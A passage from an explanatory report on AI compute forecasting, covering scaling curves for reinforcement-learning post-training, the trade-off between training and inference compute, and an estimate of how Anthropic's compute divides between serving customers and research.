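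GPT-5 does not show that extra pre-training had stopped working, because showing that would require comparing it with a larger model that had the same post-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not build one because it lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments, and competitors were pressing it to release something. A 10²⁷ FLOP run would also have occupied at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips that OpenAI had at the start of 2025, according to an Epoch AI analyst quoted by Transformer.

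Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, even with a smaller final training run, probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

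## Estimating returns to reinforcement learning

Better post-training contributed much to GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5, so forecasters need to estimate the gains from more RL. Most of the evidence comes from RL on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers measure performance on these problems by the pass rate, the share of attempts that give a correct answer, which cannot exceed 1.

### Why a power law fits badly

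The pre-training formula has a counterpart for pass rates, R = A − D/C^B, where R is the pass rate, C is RL compute, A is the ceiling, and D and B are constants. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tested this power law in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) on a run whose pass rate levelled off near 0.65. When they fitted it to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the estimated ceiling was 1.0. Excluding the data before 5,000 hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The estimate was accurate only when they fitted late data alone, such as from 30,000 to 60,000 hours, which left little to predict.

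A power law has the wrong shape for these runs because it implies that returns diminish from the very start. After an initial jump, the pass rates rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again when plotted against the logarithm of compute. A power law also predicts negative pass rates at very low compute. Researchers can discard early data until the law fits, but RL runs provide few measurements, with only about 75 in the largest run.

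### The saturating curve

Khatri and colleagues use an S-shaped curve instead:

gain = (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

The gain is the rise in pass rate since the start of RL. R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling, so the largest possible gain is A − R₀. Cmid is the compute needed to reach half of that gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

| Compute relative to Cmid | Share of gain, B = 1 | Share of gain, B = 2 |
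|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% | 1% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 90% |
| 9 | 90% | 99% |
| 27 | 96% | 99.9% |

Suppose a model solves 30% of problems before RL, its ceiling is 60%, Cmid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It reaches 45% after 10,000 GPU-hours of RL and 57% after 90,000. Reaching 59.7% would take 990,000. In general, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes 9^(1/B) times Cmid.

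Well above Cmid, the S-curve is almost identical to the power law with a ceiling, which is why the power law worked on late data. On the same run, the S-curve gave a ceiling of 0.645 whether the fit began at 1,500 or 5,000 hours.

### The ScaleRL experiments

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Most of their runs trained a dense 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems. A standard update used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each. Every 100 updates, the team measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. A typical run used 64 chips to generate rollouts and 16 to update the model.

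The team first tested changes to a baseline recipe one at a time, mostly in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed each choice in turn in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. They then fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a much longer run and used it to predict the pass rate up to 100,000. The measured rates closely followed the prediction.

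This forecast was an easier test than it sounds. By the run's fitted parameters, 93% of the gain had been achieved by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000, so the forecast covered a rise of at most 3 percentage points. The result is good evidence that the recipe stays stable in a long run, but weaker evidence that a short run can reveal the ceiling.

Some choices changed the estimated ceiling, including numerical precision. The software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the updates depend on the ratio between the two. Using 32-bit numbers in the last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A different training objective also raised it substantially. Other choices, such as how the team normalised scores and whether chips kept generating during updates, mainly changed how quickly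 training approached the ceiling.

However, removing the precision fix from the finished recipe made little difference. All the 16,000-hour runs had ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, which is also the margin of error the team derived from three repeat runs. The fix did help again on a larger model. A ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, so a forecaster can't add up improvements that researchers measured separately.

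Changes to the scale of training had clearer effects:

| Run | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Batch of 2,048 rollouts instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

### When the early leader loses

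Larger batches and longer answers raise the ceiling but delay the gains. The next table applies the fitted parameters to the standard run and the run with longer answers, assuming both start at a 30% pass rate.

| GPU-hours | Standard answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 45% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 45% |
| 35,000 | 61% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

A developer who compared standard and longer answers at 10,000 hours would find standard answers well ahead, even though longer answers would be the better choice for a run of 100,000 hours. Khatri and colleagues advise developers to raise the ceiling before improving speed, but a short test may not show which method has the higher ceiling. At 4,000 hours, the run with longer answers would have made only 12% of its eventual gain.

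### How early the ceiling shows

The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. With B = 1, tripling compute from a third of Cmid adds 25% of the total gain, and tripling it again adds another 25%. A straight line through those points reaches 100% of the gain at 9 times Cmid and 125% at 27 times, while the curve reaches 90% and 96%.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the straight line and the S-curve on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They fitted both to the first 200 updates, then continued training to 350 updates, nearly doubling the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable within the fitted range. Beyond it, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were accurate for mathematics and for average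 scores, but less accurate for coding and planning.

The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* had the same problem. Most of the RL runs ended before levelling off, so the team fitted straight lines and estimated ceilings for only one model size. According to Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Meta has reported that the training scores of its commercial model Muse Spark also rose in a straight line. A run still far from its ceiling would follow a straight line however high the ceiling was. Without data from after scores begin to level off, a forecaster should give both a straight-line prediction and one with a ceiling, treating the straight line as the optimistic one.

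### Dividing an RL budget

A developer also has to decide how to spend a given amount of RL compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divide it into three factors:

C = problems per update × rollouts per problem × number of updates

Here C is measured in rollouts, not FLOP. With 32 problems per update, a budget of 2,048,000 rollouts allows 8,000 updates with 8 rollouts per problem, 1,000 updates with 64, or 125 updates with 512. The team tested such choices in about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their main experiments used a set of easy problems, where the starting model succeeded on 30–60% of attempts, and a set of hard problems, where it succeeded on at most about 6%.

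On both sets, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. With few rollouts, the model improved quickly but stalled early. On the easy set, 512 rollouts gave the best results at the largest budgets, and 2,048 did no better. On the hard set, the best number levelled off at a lower value.

The rise has several causes. The algorithm compares each rollout's score with the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 8% with 8 rollouts, 47% with 64, and 99% with 512. More rollouts also make the estimated average less noisy.

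Cheng, Xie and colleagues emphasize interference, where an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. Even on the easy set, the model's pass rate on some problems fell to nearly zero during training. At equal compute, runs with 128 rollouts per problem improved more evenly across problems than runs with 8. In a simplified theoretical case with no interference, using the compute for more updates would be better than using it for more rollouts per problem.

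The best number of rollouts levels off because extra rollouts can't make up for the limits of a fixed starting model and problem set. When the team cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number stopped rising at 256, and using 512 led to overfitting. On hard problem sets, very large numbers of rollouts also waste compute on problems the model never solves, which leaves fewer updates for learning from the ones it sometimes solves.

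The number of problems per update affected the final score less than the number of rollouts did. On the easy set, varying the number of problems changed the score by 1.9%, while varying the number of rollouts changed it by 9.2%. On the hard set, the changes were 2.2% and 3.1%. The team advises developers to choose the number of rollouts from the fitted trend, use the smallest number of problems that keeps training stable, and put the remaining compute into updates.

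Khatri and colleagues found that the number of rollouts per problem made little difference, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed, so more rollouts per problem meant fewer problems per batch. Their result doesn't rule out that many more rollouts per problem would help at larger compute budgets.

### Model size and pre-training

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied the same RL recipe to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They fitted a power law to the failure rate, which is 1 minus the pass rate:

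failure rate ∝ C^(−k), where k = Kmax / (1 + N₀/N)

The exponent k rises with model size, N, towards a limit, Kmax. One of their fits for models without earlier instruction training has Kmax = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion, which implies the following:

| Parameters | Reduction in failures from ten times the RL compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1% |
| 7 billion | 10% |
| 14 billion | 15% |
| 32 billion | 20% |
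| 72 billion | 23% |
| Limit for very large models | 27% |

Larger models therefore gain more from RL, but the advantage shrinks beyond about 32 billion parameters. At small budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one because each update took less compute, so it could make more of them. The formula, when fitted to the smaller models, predicted how quickly the largest would improve. It also fitted Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, although with a lower Kmax.

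This power law seems to contradict the S-curve, since it implies that a model with enough compute would eventually solve every problem. This is probably because the runs mostly covered the steep part of the S-curve. Tan and colleagues also offer an S-shaped alternative, with a floor on failures, that fits their data. The power law is safer for comparing models within the tested range than for predicting a ceiling. Even if it continued to hold, halving the 72-billion-parameter model's failures would take more than 400 times the compute.

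Their compute figures leave out generating the rollouts and running the reference model. Including both would raise the totals by about two thirds at every model size, so the exponents would not change.

Returns to RL depend on a model's pre-training as well as its size. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports RL experiments on chess models with different amounts of pre-training. Models with a lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL, and this correlation became stronger as RL compute grew. Models pre-trained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The same pattern appeared in mathematics among versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens.

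An RL curve from one model may understate the returns for a larger or better-trained successor. For example, the mixture-of-experts model that Khatri and colleagues trained outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute. A forecaster who expects both pretraining and RL to grow should not assume that the RL curve will stay the same as the starting model improves.

### Evidence from game-playing agents

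Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, use RL to train small neural networks from scratch to play one of two video games, Starpilot or Craftax. Their numbers do not carry over to language models, but their experiments test extrapolation over a wider range of compute than the studies above.

The choice of measure made a large difference. Average game score extrapolated poorly because a game's rewards may not rise smoothly as an agent improves. The team therefore used Elo ratings, from chess. They ran every agent on the same set of game instances, counted the higher score on each as a win, and calculated ratings from the results. They then fitted a straight line to the ratings against the logarithm of compute, using runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. The predictions were off by the equivalent of about 6 percentage points in win rate at 10¹⁸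 FLOP, and were about 11 points too optimistic in both games at 10¹⁹.

The overall trend in Craftax also hid a reversal. A larger model was ahead at 10¹⁴ FLOP, a smaller one at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger one again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that around the middle budget, the agents were learning to enter a dungeon and giving up fighting, which needs less capacity than keeping both skills. This resembles the interference between mathematics problems. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law can hold for every RL environment, because the result depends on how the rewards interact with learning.

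### Limits of the evidence

The language-model curves mostly measure performance on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the test problems usually come from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on such a test can rise without improvement elsewhere. In the ScaleRL experiments, runs with small batches stalled on outside benchmarks while their validation scores were still rising. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests but helped little with code or science, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

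The fitted ceilings also assume a fixed set of problems. A developer that keeps adding harder problems or new kinds of task during training changes the curve, so a ceiling of 0.65 on one set is not a limit on what RL can achieve. Reusing problems does less harm than a forecaster might expect from pre-training, perhaps because the model writes new answers each time. Tan and colleagues saw no significant harm from up to 25 passes over the same problems, though 100 passes caused overfitting.

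Pass rates also depend on the number of attempts. On several mathematics benchmarks, Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that RL raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task where the starting model rarely succeeded, RL raised the pass rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. A curve of single-attempt pass rates can therefore overstate the benefit of RL to users who can generate many answers and check them.

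The experiments are small by commercial standards. The longest ScaleRL run used about as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, though on newer chips. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI had already increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3. Forecasts for current models therefore extrapolate in model size, compute and type of task at once.

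The type of task may matter most, because developers increasingly train models as agents that take many actions before receiving a score. Khatri and colleagues left such training to future work. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares agents before and after this kind of training, and finds that RL mainly improves their ability to recover from errors and persist through long tasks, rather than improving every action. The gains may also depend on how many steps an agent is allowed, so forecasters should check that a reported success rate uses a realistic limit.

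*EdgeBench* (2026) reports that agents' scores, averaged over 134 tasks, followed an S-curve over 12 hours of work when plotted against the logarithm of time spent working. Curves fitted to the earlier hours predicted later scores with a typical error of less than one point out of 100. These curves help predict what an agent will achieve if it works for longer, but they don't show how much it would improve with more RL training.

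## Weighing training against compute spent on answers

A developer can also get better results from a finished model by spending more compute on each question. Training uses compute once, but longer answers use extra compute on every question, so the choice between them depends heavily on how much people will use the model.

### Ways to spend more on a question

The simplest way to spend more compute on an answer is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning. The model can also revise its first answer or make many separate attempts, which requires a method for choosing among them.

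If a program can recognise a correct answer, a model can make many attempts and only one needs to succeed. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Repeated attempts suit code with reliable tests and proofs that software can check.

Without a checker, the developer can have the model answer the same question several times and use the most common answer, as in a vote. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that with enough votes, the outcome depends only on whether the correct answer is more likely than the most likely wrong one. Suppose a question has two plausible answers. If the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote among 5 attempts is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right 98% of the time. If the model picks the right one only 40% of the time, the vote among 5 is right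 32% of the time, and the vote among 101 is right 2% of the time.

A second model trained to score answers can pick out a correct answer that most attempts missed. It can also guide a search by scoring unfinished solutions. In beam search, the model writes several versions of the next step, keeps the best-scoring ones and continues from those. With this kind of search, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters roughly matched one with 32 billion on three mathematics datasets, according to *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026).

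### What the extra compute returns

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, ran the best-known early experiments. They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 up to 256 attempts at each of 500 competition mathematics problems, sorted into five levels of difficulty. Beam search did best with few attempts, but with many it often did worse than scoring complete answers and picking the highest-scoring one, because it found solutions that scored well without being correct. Some of these ended in repetitive filler, and others were only a step or two long. More search lowered accuracy on the easiest problems and raised it on harder ones, except for the hardest fifth, where no method made much progress.

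Choosing the method by each problem's difficulty gave about the same accuracy as picking the best answer from many attempts, with as little as a quarter of the compute (16 attempts instead of 64, for example). This comparison doesn't count the compute used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem.

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) ran a larger comparison in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generating more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. No method was best for every model, and wider beam search either lowered accuracy or made no difference. Their beam search kept the partial answers to which the model assigned the highest probability and used no scorer, so this result does not contradict the gains from search guided by one.

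The value of long reasoning also varied between models. The table shows the accuracy of each model's shorter and longer answers.

| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |

The models happened to produce answers of these lengths. A long answer may be a sign that the model is stuck, so the figures do not show that cutting R1's reasoning short would make it more accurate.

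Newer models seem to make better use of large budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks and found that larger token budgets substantially raised scores in several fields, including cybersecurity and advanced mathematics. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that new models tend to gain most when spending is high, reaching scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price.

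On reasoning benchmarks, a hundredfold increase in inference compute commonly raises a score from about 20% to 80%, according to *How well does RL scale*, an October 2025 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. At that rate, each additional 10 percentage points requires about 2.2 times as much compute. As with RL, plotting the score against the logarithm of compute gives an S-curve that is straight only in the middle, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains.

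Long answers are not always evidence of these returns. A software project twice as large needs roughly twice as many tokens because there is more to write. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more compute on a task of fixed size. For the latter, it gives an illustrative rate of eight times the compute to handle tasks twice as long.

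### The exchange rule

Snell and colleagues also compared their model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. Training and running a model M times as large multiplies both costs by M. If the developer spends the same total on the small model, its inference compute can grow by this factor:

M + 3 × (training tokens ÷ tokens served) × (M − 1)

If the large model has 14 times as many parameters as the small one (M = 14) and the developer serves 0.16 tokens per training token, the small model can use 258 times its usual compute on answers for the same total compute. That factor falls to 63 at 0.79 tokens served per training token, and to 16 at 22. The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions when few tokens were served. The large one did better on the hardest questions, and often when use was heavy. The test somewhat favoured the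 small model, because the large one had no extra training data and no extra attempts.

A more general rule uses T, the training compute, and I, the inference compute over the model's whole life. If, for a given number of questions, the score rises linearly with the logarithm of each, with slopes a and b, then every mix with the same value of T^a × I^b gives the same score.

Raising T by 1% allows the developer to cut I by about (a/b)%. This costs 0.01 × T and saves 0.01 × (a/b) × I. At the cheapest mix the two amounts are equal, so:

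T/I = a/b

If the exponents are equal, the developer should spend equal amounts of compute on training and inference. Epoch AI reaches the same rule in its article on allocating compute between the two. In its example, a developer spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times the training compute allows a tenth of the inference compute, the developer can spend 10 units on each and get the same quality for 20 units instead of 101.

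The exponents differ by method. Epoch AI takes the ranges below from a 2023 survey of such trade-offs, and the last two columns follow from those ranges.

| Method | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | a/b | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model trained for longer | 16-fold | 5-fold | 0.6 | 37% |
| Tree search in game-playing models | 40-fold | 40-fold | 1.0 | 50% |
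| Many attempts, costly checking | 10-fold | 28-fold | 1.45 | 59% |
| Many attempts, cheap checking | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 67% |

MIRI's more recent *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute. This gives a/b = 1.4 and puts training at 58% of total compute.

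Moderate departures from the best split waste little compute. With equal exponents, a three-to-one split takes 15% more compute than an even one to reach the same performance, while a ten-to-one split takes 74% more. The rule is therefore a reason to doubt forecasts in which either training or inference gets far more compute than the other, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a 40% share from a 60% share.

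The expected number of questions affects how much compute to spend on training and on each answer, even though T/I stays the same. With equal exponents, a developer who expects 100 times as many questions should train with ten times the compute and spend a tenth as much on each answer. Unsolved mathematics problems are at the other extreme, since each needs solving only once. When OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in October 2026, it had used an average of three hours of "Pro-level" compute per question, according to the newsletter *AI #189*.

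### What breaks the rule

The rule works only while more of one input can replace some of the other. MIRI found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined. Past that point, b is close to zero and only better training helps. If a shortage of text forces a developer to repeat its data many times, extra pre-training returns less, a falls, and the best mix moves towards inference. MIRI also found that larger models gained more from each extra token on long, hard tasks, while smaller models gained more on easy tasks, so a single exchange rate will be wrong for some users.

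The time a user can wait also limits how much compute can be spent on an answer. A model can work on separate attempts in parallel, but it has to generate the tokens within each attempt one after another. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that one long chain of reasoning needed fewer tokens than a vote among several attempts, but the vote reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster. The method that uses the fewest FLOP may therefore be too slow for a customer who is waiting.

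Epoch AI also assumes that a unit of compute costs the same for training and inference. In practice, memory limits inference more than training, and compute used later will probably be cheaper. Measuring T and I in dollars deals with both problems, but not with the assumption that developers know future demand when they plan the training run.

### Choosing model size and attempts together

The exchange rule takes no account of how the developer divides training compute between model size and data. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, choose both along with the number of attempts, k. They add a term to the standard loss formula:

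L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L measures failure to produce the right answer in any of k attempts, and G and γ are fitted constants. The developer has one budget for training (6ND) and another for inference (2Nk for each token position). If the inference budget is fixed, halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts, which favours small models trained on a lot of text.

They fitted this formula, and a second one that predicts accuracy directly, to 106 models of 5 to 901 million parameters. In one test, every model was trained with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and given the same inference budget. On a word-prediction task, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9% using about 27 attempts. The best model with a conventional balance of size and data had 455 million parameters and scored 27.3% using about two attempts. The smaller model had trained on roughly 3,100 tokens per parameter,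 compared with about 20 for the larger one.

Small, heavily trained models did best on all eight tasks, and they kept their advantage after fine-tuning on three of them. However, the scores count a question as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes a perfect checker to pick out the correct answer. A developer who chose answers by vote would gain less from the extra attempts. All the models were also tiny, and some scores were very low. On one set of science questions, the better model scored 0.14% and the other 0.07%.

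*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), a mathematical study, gives another reason not to cut training too far. In its simplified model, training also makes each further attempt more useful, up to a point. Up to that point, calculations that assume fixed exponents underestimate the value of extra training.

### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

RL competes for the same money, and Ord argues that scaling it up improves performance much less than a similar increase in inference compute. Ord compares two OpenAI charts of o1's exam scores, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. Both horizontal axes seem to cover a hundredfold range. Over that range, the score rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute. Ord reads the RL slope as half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take four tenfold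 increases in compute instead of two, or 10,000 times as much RL compute.

Calculating from the rounded scores gives about 4,300 times, so the estimate is rough. A later OpenAI chart gives it some support, since scores rose from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. Ord also notes that o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks, as expected if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute. OpenAI has not disclosed that ratio, so this comparison is weak evidence.

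Early RL scaling was still worthwhile, because a tenfold increase from about 1% of pre-training compute added only about 9% to the total. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concludes that RL can't be scaled up with little extra compute for much longer, and that most further gains will require longer reasoning, which increases the compute used for every answer.

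Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence is thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and the slopes rest on a few points. RL methods have probably improved since. In one published comparison, a newer recipe improved more than twice as fast as an older algorithm, though the comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3 did. The reply still accepts that scaling inference often seems more efficient than scaling RL for tasks a model can already solve with more inference, and that RL achieves much of its effect by making longer outputs useful.

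Ord's figures, even if right, don't imply that developers should stop increasing RL. A slope half as steep means a/b = 0.5, so by the exchange rule a developer should expand RL until it uses about half as much compute as lifetime inference. That could be a very large amount for a heavily used model. The calculation assumes that the developer can shorten answers as RL improves the model, which is doubtful for tasks that need many steps.

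### The falling cost of a fixed ability

The reply's other objection is that high costs per answer do not last. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimated that the cost generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

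Seven months later, a fuller analysis, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), estimated a faster fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, of about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and uses the cheapest model able to reach each score. The cost falls by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a score, and by 32% a quarter two years later.

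In their main example, a score of 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 725-fold drop. (Guessing scores zero on this scale, so 75% means 81.25% of answers were correct, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains.) At the average rate of decline, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months. Part of the difference may come from an 80% price cut for Luna, a factor of five, which OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced on 30 July 2026.

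These are prices, so they reflect profit margins and competition as well as compute. Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and few customers switch every time a new cheapest model appears. Estimates also vary by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

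The trend weakens Ord's claim of a lasting burden, but it does not make the newest abilities cheap when they first appear. Redwood Research provides more direct evidence. It capped the cost of AI work relative to the cost of paying a human, and under every cap it tried, the length of task that AI could complete still doubled about every three months. AI may succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of a given length, which would make this result look better than it is.

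Falling costs give developers a reason to spend less on a training run. If a cheaper model will replace theirs within a year, they have less time to earn back the cost of an expensive run.

### A costlier run or longer answers

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and uses 10¹⁵ FLOP on each answer. At MIRI's exchange rate, using about 25 times as much compute on each answer would bring the same improvement as training with ten times as much. The table gives the total FLOP for training and use.

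| Plan | 100 million questions | 100 billion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Costlier training run | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Cheapest mix under the rule | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |

At low use, longer answers take an eighth as much compute as a larger training run, but at high use the larger run takes less than a tenth as much as longer answers. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* calculates the break-even point by dividing the extra training compute by the compute saved per unit of use, which here gives just under 4 billion questions. The choice at these two levels does not depend on the exact exchange rate between training and inference. If a tenfold increase in training compute were worth anywhere from 10 to 100 times the inference compute, the break-even point would range from 10 billion questions down to 0.9 billion.

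Longer answers could still keep users waiting too long. A model with 100 billion active parameters can generate 5,000 tokens with 10¹⁵ FLOP, which takes 50 seconds at 100 tokens a second. An answer 25 times as long would take about 21 minutes, unless the developer could replace some of the reasoning with parallel attempts.

Demand is harder to deal with. If the developer sees a 95% chance of low use and a 5% chance of high use, the larger training run has the lower expected total, 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP against 1.4 × 10²⁶, although it will probably be the wrong choice. Starting with longer answers and training the better model only if use passes a billion questions would reduce the expected total to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That plan works only if the developer can find enough spare chips at that point and its customers accept slow answers until the new model is ready.

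## Dividing a company's compute between serving and research

The exchange rule gives the cheapest division of compute for a developer that knows its future demand. Company accounts show how developers divided their spending on compute. They don't test the rule directly, because they combine experiments and failed runs with the training of released models, but they are the best evidence on how much compute serves users and how much is used internally.

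Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and amended it in early November. Outsiders have to rely on leaks for information about OpenAI.

### From accounts to a division

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the total spent on compute for all purposes. Anthropic reports this as compute and infrastructure, which covers chips, data centres and power, as Hindustan Times explains.
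2. Assign the cost of revenue to serving. This is what a company spends directly on supplying what it sells, which for an AI developer is mostly inference for paying customers. It can also include items such as customer support and payment fees, so it is an upper limit on compute for paying customers.
3. Find where the company books its free users. They bring in no revenue, so their compute may fall under another heading, such as sales and marketing. If the company gives no figure, use the highest plausible one.
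4. Subtract both amounts from the total. The remainder is research compute, including the developer's own use of its models. Steps 2 and 3 give upper limits, so this is a lower limit.

For step 3, it helps if a company calculates its gross margin (the share of revenue left after serving costs) both with and without free users. Anthropic did this in leaked projections for 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reports a margin of 50% for paying users alone and 47% with free users included. On projected revenue of $4.7 billion, the difference is about $140 million. Because both margins are rounded, the true figure could be between about $90 million and $190 million.

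### Anthropic in the first half of 2026

Tom's Hardware applied this method to the prospectus. In the table, the totals and the cost of revenue are Anthropic's figures, and the other two rows are the outlet's estimates.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
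| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Total spending almost quadrupled in a year. Research and internal use grew about fivefold, while the cost of serving customers rose 2.3-fold, even though revenue rose 14-fold.

These limits hold only if Anthropic books all the compute it provides for customers under the headings in steps 2 and 3. The company does not disclose how it splits its shared pool of chips. Chips that it keeps ready for peaks in customer demand can be used for research at quieter times, and an accountant could reasonably charge those hours to either serving customers or research. If a tenth of the whole bill was standby capacity booked under research, the share for paying customers could be as high as 37%.

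The remainder also includes non-research work, because Anthropic's staff use Claude for ordinary tasks. This internal use may be large. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

The research and development expense in Anthropic's accounts is easy to misread as spending on compute alone, but it also includes salaries and share awards. OnlyCFO (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1* that moving half of this expense into the cost of revenue would lower the gross margin for the first half of 2026 from about 85% to 55.5%. That implies research and development expenses of about $9.7 billion, which is more than Anthropic's entire compute bill.

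The second is sales and marketing, which includes the cut cloud companies take for reselling Claude. Based on margins Tom's Hardware calculated, partner fees and marketing came to about $3.1 billion. These fees pay for distribution, not chips. Counting them as serving would raise serving's apparent share of compute from 27% to 61%.

OnlyCFO also questions how separate research and serving are. Anthropic's models go out of date quickly, and versions released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. The company therefore could not cut research sharply and expect to keep its revenue for long. This makes a rapid shift from research to serving less likely than the high gross margin might suggest, though it does not change the division of compute.

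### The third quarter

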